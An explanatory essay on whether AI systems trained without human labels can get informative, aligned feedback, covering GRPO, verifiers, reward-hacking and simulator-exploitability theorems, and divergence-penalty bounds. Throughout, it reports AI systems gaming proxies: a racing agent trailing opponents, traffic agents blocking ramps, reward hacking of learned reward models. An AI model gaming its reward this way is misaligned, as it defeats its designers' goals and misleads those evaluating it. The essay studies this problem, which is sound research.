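# Can AI systems that train without human labels be guaranteed informative, aligned feedback?

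## What feedback without human labels is, and what a guarantee would have to cover

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its outputs numerical scores, called rewards, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. In a language model, training adjusts the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a question. For chat assistants, the reward has usually come indirectly from people. Annotators compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second model to those comparisons, and that model scores the policy's responses. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and on hard problems annotators may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so developers have turned to rewards that nobody assigns by hand. These rewards can come from a program that checks an answer, another model that grades it, the outcome of a game, or an instrument's measurement.

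Any such signal is a proxy for the intended goal, which is whatever the designers want from the system, whether or not anything in training measures it. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) listed what a system would need to keep improving on proxies alone. The first item was "sufficiently informative and aligned feedback". Whether anyone can guarantee such feedback depends on how a reward acts on a policy.

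### How a reward changes a policy

A common training method for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works by comparing each response with others to the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy writes 16 responses, and a program gives each one a reward. The training algorithm then computes an "advantage" for response *i*:

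A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Only differences within the group matter, so adding ten points to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged.

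R1-Zero's reward came from fixed rules, and no annotator wrote or ranked its reasoning. A program compared final answers in mathematics with reference answers and ran code against test cases. A minor rule also checked the format. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Closed systems, observers and proxies

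Schaul analyses a closed system, a training set-up that receives nothing from outside once it has started. An observer outside the system defines how well the policy inside it performs, but the observer's judgement never enters training. The policy therefore has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function or a stored set of preferences. Schaul speaks of self-improvement when the policy's performance, as the observer judges it, keeps rising and the policy's own outputs shape its later learning.

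Schaul gives three conditions for a system to master any desired capability. First, the feedback must carry enough information to learn from and must agree with the observer's judgement for as long as training lasts. Second, a policy that generates its own training data must keep producing data across everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not ensure this coverage, because a reward can rank the best response first even if the policy never writes that response. Third, the system needs enough computing power and memory, which Schaul sets aside as a constraint that time may remove. Schaul's abstract presents the conditions as sufficient, and the body of the paper presents them as necessary. Both claims rest on arguments from experience with reinforcement learning, without a proof.

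Real systems are rarely closed in this strict sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study loops in which an automatic signal drives improvement while people audit the results. The closed system is useful as a limiting case because it shows what the signal has to do when nobody steps in.

Schaul argues that in reinforcement learning, "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". If a bad habit earns a low reward, training makes the policy less likely to repeat it. But the intended goal does not appear in the formula for the advantage, so if the rewards are wrong, training pushes the policy towards the error.

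*TRUER* (2026) works through an example with a majority-vote reward, which rewards the policy for giving its own most common answer to a question. Of 32 responses, 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are right, and 4 are wrong in other ways. The 18 each receive a reward of 1, and the other 14 receive 0. By the formula above, the popular wrong answer has an advantage of about +0.88 and the right answer has one of about −1.13. The update makes the wrong answer more likely to win the next vote, and by a larger margin.

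Feedback can also drift when the grader learns from its own output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a judge model that had to infer the grading criteria from a conversation and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. Although the responses it graded stayed the same, it accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its critiques looked plausible in every round. This observation comes from work in progress, but it fits the paper's general argument that a loop fed only by the model's own outputs and random numbers cannot gain information about the task.

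Li and colleagues call such a loop "information-closed", which is narrower than Schaul's term. A system with a fixed proof checker inside it is closed in Schaul's sense, because nothing enters after the start, but open in theirs, because the checker carries information that the model lacks. Their result therefore does not rule out improvement in a system that is closed in Schaul's sense, provided that the system contains a fixed grader relevant to the task.

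### Informative and aligned feedback

Feedback is informative if it separates better responses from worse ones often and clearly enough to learn from. It is aligned if it ranks responses by how well they meet the intended goal, and keeps doing so during training. The answer-matching reward used to train R1-Zero had both properties on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

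*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes two cases from video games in which feedback was either informative or aligned, but not both. When OpenAI trained agents for the team game Dota 2, it tried using only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. This signal was aligned, because the designers wanted the agents to win, but it gave them little to learn from. Training ran about ten times slower than with a richer reward and partly stalled midway. In the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers rewarded an agent for its progress around the track. This gave the agent plenty to learn from, but it learned to stay behind a fast opponent, where it could keep making progress without risking a collision. The researchers had to add a reward for overtaking.

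Feedback can appear informative when it is neither informative nor aligned. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a group of eight correct responses and a grader that flips each verdict with a probability of 2%. About 15% of such groups will contain at least one flipped verdict, so their responses will seem to differ in quality. If one correct response is marked wrong, it receives an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven receive +0.35 each, a difference due entirely to grading error. A developer who measured useful signal by counting groups with mixed verdicts would include these groups.

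*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction mathematically. It measures alignment by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the true goal. It measures information by reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's reward from the mean, over the responses that the current policy is likely to write. A reward of 0.501 for every right answer and 0.500 for every wrong one always ranks right answers above wrong ones but has almost no variance.

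They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least of the order of the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower at improving true performance than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, though their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with this result. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a reward that works well for one language model can give nearly equal scores to another's responses, and nobody can certify a reward as informative without considering the policy it will train.

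### When a correct grader has nothing to compare

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge a reward gap of 0.001 along with any noise of similar size. It cannot enlarge a gap of zero, which is common when rewards are either 0 or 1.

Take a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a response, and suppose that it never errs. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly, and let it make *n* independent tries. All the tries succeed with probability p^n, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In both cases every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. (As *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, and that penalty still has an effect.)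 The probability of a group with both successes and failures is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.01 and n = 16, 0.99^16 is about 0.851 and 0.01^16 is negligible, which leaves a probability of about 0.149 that a group has mixed rewards. About 85% of the groups therefore give the policy no learning signal, even though the verifier is perfect.

| Success rate *p* | 8 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
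| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question the policy gets right 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 1% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same calculation to define a band of useful difficulty, with success rates from 0.2 to 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups are mixed. Real question sets contain many questions outside that band. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions drawn at random from 17,398 mathematics problems, with eight tries per question. Over the whole run, 45.8% of the groups were mixed. On logic puzzles, the figure was 37.2%.

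The shortage returns as the policy improves, this time because every response to a question is correct. *DAPO* (2025), from a team led by ByteDance, reports that the number of such questions kept growing during training. The team discarded groups with uniform rewards and drew new questions until the batch was full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this abandons the hard questions, whose responses are almost always all wrong, and proposes spending more tries on them. That works but takes many tries. At a success rate of 1%, a 95% chance of at least one correct response requires about 300.

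A rare success can also lead training to reinforce bad reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates the advantage of a correct response as the square root of the ratio of wrong to right responses. A single success among 16 responses therefore has an advantage of about 3.9, while each of eight successes would have an advantage of 1. If the policy reached its only right answer by a lucky guess, training most strongly reinforces reasoning that did not produce the answer, even if the verifier graded every answer correctly.

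### Why the usual training signals fall short

Schaul thinks none of the main training signals for language models meets the feedback condition in a closed system. In next-word prediction, the first stage of training, the model learns from real text. But the most likely next word is often not the most useful one, and the method gives no guidance beyond the text already collected.

Live human preferences fail for a different reason. A person who answers questions during training is an outside input, so the system is no longer closed. Schaul also counts these preferences as aligned by definition, which is a strong assumption. Mathewson notes that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own view of the day before.

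Developers can store the preferences in a learned reward model, which closes the system again. Training then pushes the policy towards responses that score well, and these move away from the responses people compared, towards ones the reward model was not trained on. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. DeepSeek's engineers did not use learned reward models to train R1-Zero because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large runs. For the later R1 model, they used preference-based rewards on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

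Schaul's own proposal is to replace the single all-purpose critic with many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule.

### Four kinds of assurance

To meet the feedback condition in full, a guarantee would have to cover the ranking of responses and the amount of contrast between them for every policy that training passes through. Each available assurance covers only part of this.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every response. If a proof checker for formal mathematics has no bugs, any proof it accepts establishes the stated theorem, regardless of how the policy came to write it or how hard it was trained to get proofs accepted. This doesn't guarantee that the stated theorem is the one the designers had in mind, or that the feedback is informative. A verifier that rejected every response would never accept a wrong one, but the policy would learn nothing from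 it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds a similar limit for systems that check proposed changes to themselves. In the fully general case, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A guarantee is possible with time limits and a finite list of candidates, but it then applies only to the limited score that the check measures.

Schemes that make models compete, or reward them for predicting each other, tend to come with a claim that if every player already follows a certain strategy, such as answering honestly, no player can gain by switching alone. This makes the strategy an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that training will reach it or rule out other equilibria in which the players settle on something worthless.

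Other results are bounds that hold under stated assumptions. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from data, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the family of models it can reach stays under a fixed limit on its capacity to fit patterns. The proof assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A policy that trains on its own outputs shifts their distribution with each update, so anyone applying the bound to such a policy has to justify the assumption separately.

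Much of the field's evidence is a record of past success. R1-Zero's rising AIME scores show that its reward worked for that policy, on those questions, over 10,400 training steps. The same reward cannot safely be assumed to work for a stronger policy. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when the policy writes responses unlike those in the benchmark. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that no benchmark contains.

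### Where people still enter

"Without human labels" means that nobody judges individual responses for training. People still set the system up, and much of what the policy learns comes from their choices. Mathewson points out that even in Go, where the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, someone had to pick a scoring rule that a computer could apply to every final position, because rule sets differ in rare cases.

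Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that computer vision methods called "unsupervised" because they use no labels still depend on human judgement, through the choice of data and training objective. Photographs of tigers on the web mostly show the animal centred and in a standard pose, because photographers prefer it that way. An objective that treats an image and its mirror image as the same object suits cups but is harmful for road signs. One reply is that all learning involves human choices, so whether a method counts as unsupervised is only a matter of words. Lao agrees that all learning involves such choices and concludes that researchers should state them openly.

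Developers of language models often select tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, with reference answers, and 17,000 programming competition problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, so what the model practised depended partly on what could be graded. *DAPO* gathered its questions by web scraping and manual annotation, then used a language model to rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number that a program could read.

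Some projects drop the human questions as well. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) compares methods that use human-written solutions, human questions alone, or neither. On a small Gemma 4 model, its own method, which uses neither, gained 7.3 points on average, against 8.3 for a method with full solutions. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes agents that learn to use software tools "from scratch without any human data". Both start from language models already trained on large amounts of text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) shows how much that earlier training can contribute, since 1,000 worked examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a competitive reasoner. That is too few examples to teach mathematics, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

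Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the text too. Two networks started from random weights. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict the bytes that the programs produced. With more computation, the second network steadily improved at predicting natural text, images and music, none of which it had trained on. The researchers first considered rewarding the program-writer for output that was hard to predict, but saw that it could earn that reward by mixing in random bytes. They chose a different reward after trying several at small scale. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring how well the trained network predicted web text and DNA sequences, which they acknowledge as a limited leak of natural data into the process. Lao's checklist for papers that claim to learn without labels includes the question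 of whether any settings were tuned on the evaluation data.

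## What theorems say about proxies for an unstated goal

A developer who cannot state the intended goal exactly might settle for a coarser proxy, hoping that a higher proxy score will never mean a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They assume that some reward function, the "true reward", captures the intended goal, even if nobody can state it.

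By their definition, two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the average score under one and lowers it under the other. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies that the true reward scores differently. A reward that gives every policy the same score is unhackable with any other reward, but it is trivial because a policy can learn nothing from it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

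### Why ranking every response correctly is not enough

Suppose a model can give three responses to a question:

| Response | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the responses correctly, so it has perfect accuracy as Razin and colleagues define it. But a policy that always writes B averages 0.9 on the true reward and 0.1 on the proxy, while a policy that writes A half the time and C the other half averages 0.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

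Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. An unhackable proxy that gives the policy something to learn from must therefore rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

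The proof is simplest when a policy may pick one of two other policies at random and then stick to it. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, and a mixture follows a policy that is best under both with probability *w* and otherwise follows one that is worst under both. The mixture's score rises steadily with *w* under either reward, so any other policy has the same score as the mixture at some value of *w* under reward 1 and at some value under reward 2. If those values were 0.4 and 0.6, the mixture with *w* = 0.5 would score higher than the policy under reward 1 and lower under reward 2, which would make the pair hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the policies must rank in the same order under both rewards.

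Considering only the policies that score within any fixed margin of the best does not help, because that set still contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem does not imply that training will go wrong. In the table, a policy trained long enough on the proxy would end up always writing C, which is also the best response under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a reversal of any size between any two policies counts, even if training would never move from one to the other.

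The theorem also does not directly apply to real language models. A model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so training cannot make every small change to its probabilities independently. The set of policies it can reach therefore contains no open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable simplification of the true reward and one where the same simplification fails, but they give no general rule.

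### The exception for finite sets

Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must choose one of eight fixed plans, one for each combination of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. When one plan cleans one more room than another, leaving out the kitchen can make the two plans tie but cannot reverse their order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms.

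The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing the other half, earns 0.5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The exception is when the policies' visit counts, which record how often on average each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem had missed this exception. For example, consider three policies that clean the attic with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 and do nothing else. Any reward ranks them in ascending order of that probability, in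 descending order or all equal, so a non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or its exact reverse.

The exception for finite sets has some practical use, since a developer may be choosing among, say, ten saved versions of a model. But the theorem only establishes that a safe proxy exists. Checking whether a given proxy is safe requires comparing its ranking with that of the true reward, and the developer does not have the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human preferences to correct a proxy, but its guarantee of unhackability covers only two policies.

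### Learned simulators

Some systems practise inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow each action. If those predictions are wrong, the feedback can mislead even when the reward function is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. On any policy set that contains an open set, every simulator is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies matches the real one, or all the policies score equally in either the simulator or reality.

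The earlier proof does not apply here because a policy's average score is linear in the rewards but not in the simulator's probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change improves the score in the simulator but worsens it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

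The exception for finite sets does not hold in general here. The paper gives a counterexample with three policies. One earns a reward of 1 at every step whatever the simulator predicts, another earns 0 at every step, and the third always falls in between. All simulators rank these policies the same way, so none can be unexploitable without being equivalent. Because no simulator ranks them wrongly, the counterexample rules out a general guarantee for finite sets but does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on them. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow a safe but imperfect simulator.

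A positive result becomes possible if small reversals don't count. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured as total variation distance. Count a reversal only if the simulator and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. No such reversal can occur, on any policy set, as long as the effective planning horizon in steps is at most

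H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.0001 extends H to 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a simulator that is a hundred times more accurate. The error δ is the simulator's worst case over all situations and actions, including rare ones that a developer may never test.

### Must evaluation fall behind?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is unavoidable under any realistic evaluation. They start from premises that they think no alignment researcher could deny, and adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

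The theorems first assume that quality has several dimensions. For example, people value a program's passing its tests, being readable and running quickly. This assumption is hard to dispute for any task of interest.

The next assumption is that the evaluation is finite, meaning that the evaluator reports K numbers about N dimensions of quality, with K smaller than N. Reporting fewer numbers than there are qualities does not by itself cause distortion. In the model, the designers' overall judgement is a weighted sum of the N qualities, so an evaluator that reported exactly that sum would have K = 1 and would reward the right behaviour. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that the evaluator measures K of the qualities and gives the others no weight.

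Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction of improvement and leaves all the others free. But if the overall score is correct, the designers do not mind changes that leave it the same. The score needs to give each quality the right weight, and counting the numbers an evaluator reports does not show whether it does.

The model also assumes that training makes behaviour respond to the evaluation. The proof requires a specific form of this response, in which the trained system acts as if it were dividing its effort to maximise a mixture with weight λ on the measured reward and 1 − λ on the intended goal.

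Finally, effort is limited, so work on one quality takes effort away from another. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed computing budget, but the same effort can sometimes improve two qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the distortion.

Under these assumptions, the system neglects what the evaluator leaves out. Suppose a program's total quality is the sum of its test performance and its readability, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system has two units of effort to spend. The best split is one unit each, for a total quality of 2. If only the tests earn reward and λ is 0.5, the system spends 1.6 units on the tests and 0.4 on readability. Total quality falls to about 1.90, a loss of 5%. At λ = 0.9, the loss is 23%. So the model supports the claim that hacking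 occurs, but the damage can be small or large.

#### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang then assume that each tool an agent uses adds at least one new quality to check, and that each pair in a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools does too, since one tool's output may be the wrong input for another. The number of qualities then grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Suppose each tool and each pair adds one quality, and the budget covers five qualities per tool. With 10 tools, the budget covers 50 of 55 qualities, or 91%. With 100 tools, it covers 500 of 5,050, or about 10%.

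The arithmetic is right, but each input can be questioned. The fraction of pairs that interact may shrink as tools are added. If each tool interacts with at most ten others, there are at most six qualities per tool, and the same budget covers at least 83% of them however many tools there are. Wang and Huang rule out only the case where no tools interact.

They also assume that each quality costs a minimum amount to check separately, but a single test of the final result can depend on many interactions at once. For example, checking that a booked trip matches the customer's request can expose a mistake in any pair of tools used to book it. They base their argument about the budget on how engineering costs scale and offer no measurements of actual spending.

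The last step is the weakest. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion gets worse as coverage falls, citing their earlier proposition, but that proposition proves only that some loss exists. Extending the example above to many equally valuable qualities, with the measured ones rewarded equally, gives these losses relative to the best use of effort:

| Share of qualities measured | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.99 |
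|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 29% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

At λ = 0.5, lower coverage reduces the loss because the few measured qualities soon reach diminishing returns and the remaining effort goes toward the intended goal. Lower coverage is dangerous when the reward drives nearly all of the system's behaviour. How much the reward drives a given model's behaviour is an empirical question, and Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

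### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Instead of writing a proxy, developers could have the system infer what people value from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to determine those values. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees the actions but not the reward or the planner.

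Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a man who eats cake every evening may love cake and act sensibly on that, hate it and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and eat by reflex. His friends might say that he wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. All these accounts predict the same behaviour. What the man says he wants doesn't settle which is right, because speech is behaviour too, and trusting it takes a further assumption.

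Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The crude accounts (perfect success, perfect failure and pure reflex) add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its opposite.

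These statements assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is longer than the crude ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

An earlier theorem implies that whatever policy a system follows without knowing the reward, its shortfall under some possible reward is at least half as large as the worst that any policy could suffer.

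Narrowing the choice requires more than observation. It requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The reward models behind chat assistants also depend on one, that annotators tend to pick the response they value more. The result doesn't establish how few assumptions would be enough, but it does mean that even a complete record of human behaviour would not supply them.

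### What computation cannot add

In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the system can already predict the person's every action, so neither more observation nor more computing would help it. Li and colleagues' point, that a loop fed only by its own outputs cannot gain information about the task, extends to any closed system if a fixed grader counts as part of what the system starts with. Let G be the observer's goal and S everything the system contains at the start, including its data, parameters and any such grader. Whatever it computes later, Y, depends only on S and on random numbers unrelated to G. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

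I(G; Y) ≤ I(G; S)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a closed system contains the rules of chess, and its owner wants either to win games or to have games that teach beginners. If the system's contents fit both goals equally well, no amount of computation will let it guess the right one more than half the time. It can still become very good at winning, because the rules determine the best move in every position, though finding that move may take enormous computation. Information in this sense is what an ideal reasoner could deduce. Real systems deduce only a small part of it, so computation can greatly improve performance on a goal that the system's contents already specify.

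How much this matters depends on what S contains. A language model trained on a large share of the world's writing starts with a lot of evidence about people, and its developers can build in assumptions for interpreting that evidence. The inequality does not rule out that the two together are enough for most purposes. But if the observer later changes their mind, or faces a choice that nothing in S helps predict, the system has no way to learn what the observer wants.

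### Guarantees close to a reference policy

Limited guarantees are possible if training does not take the policy too far from a known starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers pick a proxy because it tracks their goal for the behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But self-driving cars trained in a traffic simulator to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, which made traffic on the motorway flow faster but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

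They measure the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. For a chat model, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. They then prove that for any new policy that never does anything the reference policy would never do,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It equals the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, taken over the new policy's actions, minus 1.

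If r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. If training raises the proxy by 0.9 with χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If further training brings the proxy gain to 1.2 and χ² to 4, the guaranteed gain is zero. At a proxy gain of 1.3 and χ² = 9, the bound is −0.625, so the true reward may be lower than before training even though the proxy is still rising.

The bound weakens quickly when training makes rare behaviour common. If a policy puts all its probability on a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, χ² is 99, and the proxy would have to rise by about six standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general, because the bound may not be positive for any policy.

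They tested a penalty on χ² in five settings. In the chat setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
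| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The true reward fell below the reference policy's in all five settings without a penalty, and rose in all five with one. The results with the penalty use the best penalty strength for each setting, and the researchers needed the true reward to identify it.

What the penalty compares also matters for agents that take many steps. Chat training usually penalises changes in the probability of each response. In the insulin simulation, slightly lower doses at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can give a general bound like theirs, so their penalty covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions.

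*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the KL divergence, another measure of distance from the reference policy and the penalty commonly used in chat training. For a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, that response's probability relative to a correctly scored one is multiplied by an extra e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The paper describes the resulting loss as growing exponentially, but if the true reward is bounded, the loss cannot exceed the range of that reward.

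They also prove that a proxy with a small average error under the reference policy leads to a small loss of true reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant in this bound is about 7 when the penalty weight β is 1 and nearly five billion when β is 0.1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing under a weak penalty. The analysis describes a policy that maximises the penalised reward exactly, but GRPO and two other training methods fell well short of that optimum in the paper's experiments.

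Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out on average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from using a proxy then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for *n* models. If the models share a bias, as models built from the same base often do, adding more only brings the policy closer to the one that bias favours.

To use any of these bounds, a developer needs to know how well the proxy matches the intended goal under the reference policy. For a verifier, that depends on how often it accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones. The developer cannot learn this from the proxy's own scores, so someone has to judge at least a sample of responses by other means.

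## Programs, tests, proof checkers and existing text as graders

A program can be a useful grader because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding a function whose slope at every point x equals x cos x takes some technique, but a few lines of code can check a proposed answer. If a model answers x sin x + cos x, a program can estimate the slope at x = 1 from the function's values just on either side of 1. The estimate is 0.540, which matches cos 1, and the program then repeats the test at other points. The answer x sin x − cos x fails at the first point because its slope there is 2.223.

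*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes LADDER, a system that trained on integration problems with a numerical check at sampled points, so nobody had to supply the right answers. Passing at a few points is strong evidence that an answer is correct. For polynomials, though not for formulas in general, the chance of accepting a wrong answer also has a known limit. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so with exact arithmetic, one test at a random whole number between 1 and a million would miss a wrong answer with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

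The check also tests only the slope, so a model could answer "the integral of t cos t from 0 to x", which has the right slope everywhere but only restates the problem. The program would need another rule to reject answers that contain an integral sign.

### Matching a reference answer

Most training on mathematics uses a stored reference answer. A program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. The program does not check the reasoning, and any mistake in the reference carries over into the reward.

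Programs often fail to recognise that two answers are the same. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end. Any rejection was then certain to be a false negative, a right response that the verifier rejects. Xin tested four checkers and scored each only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle:

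| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage check: text, number, algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, formula setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

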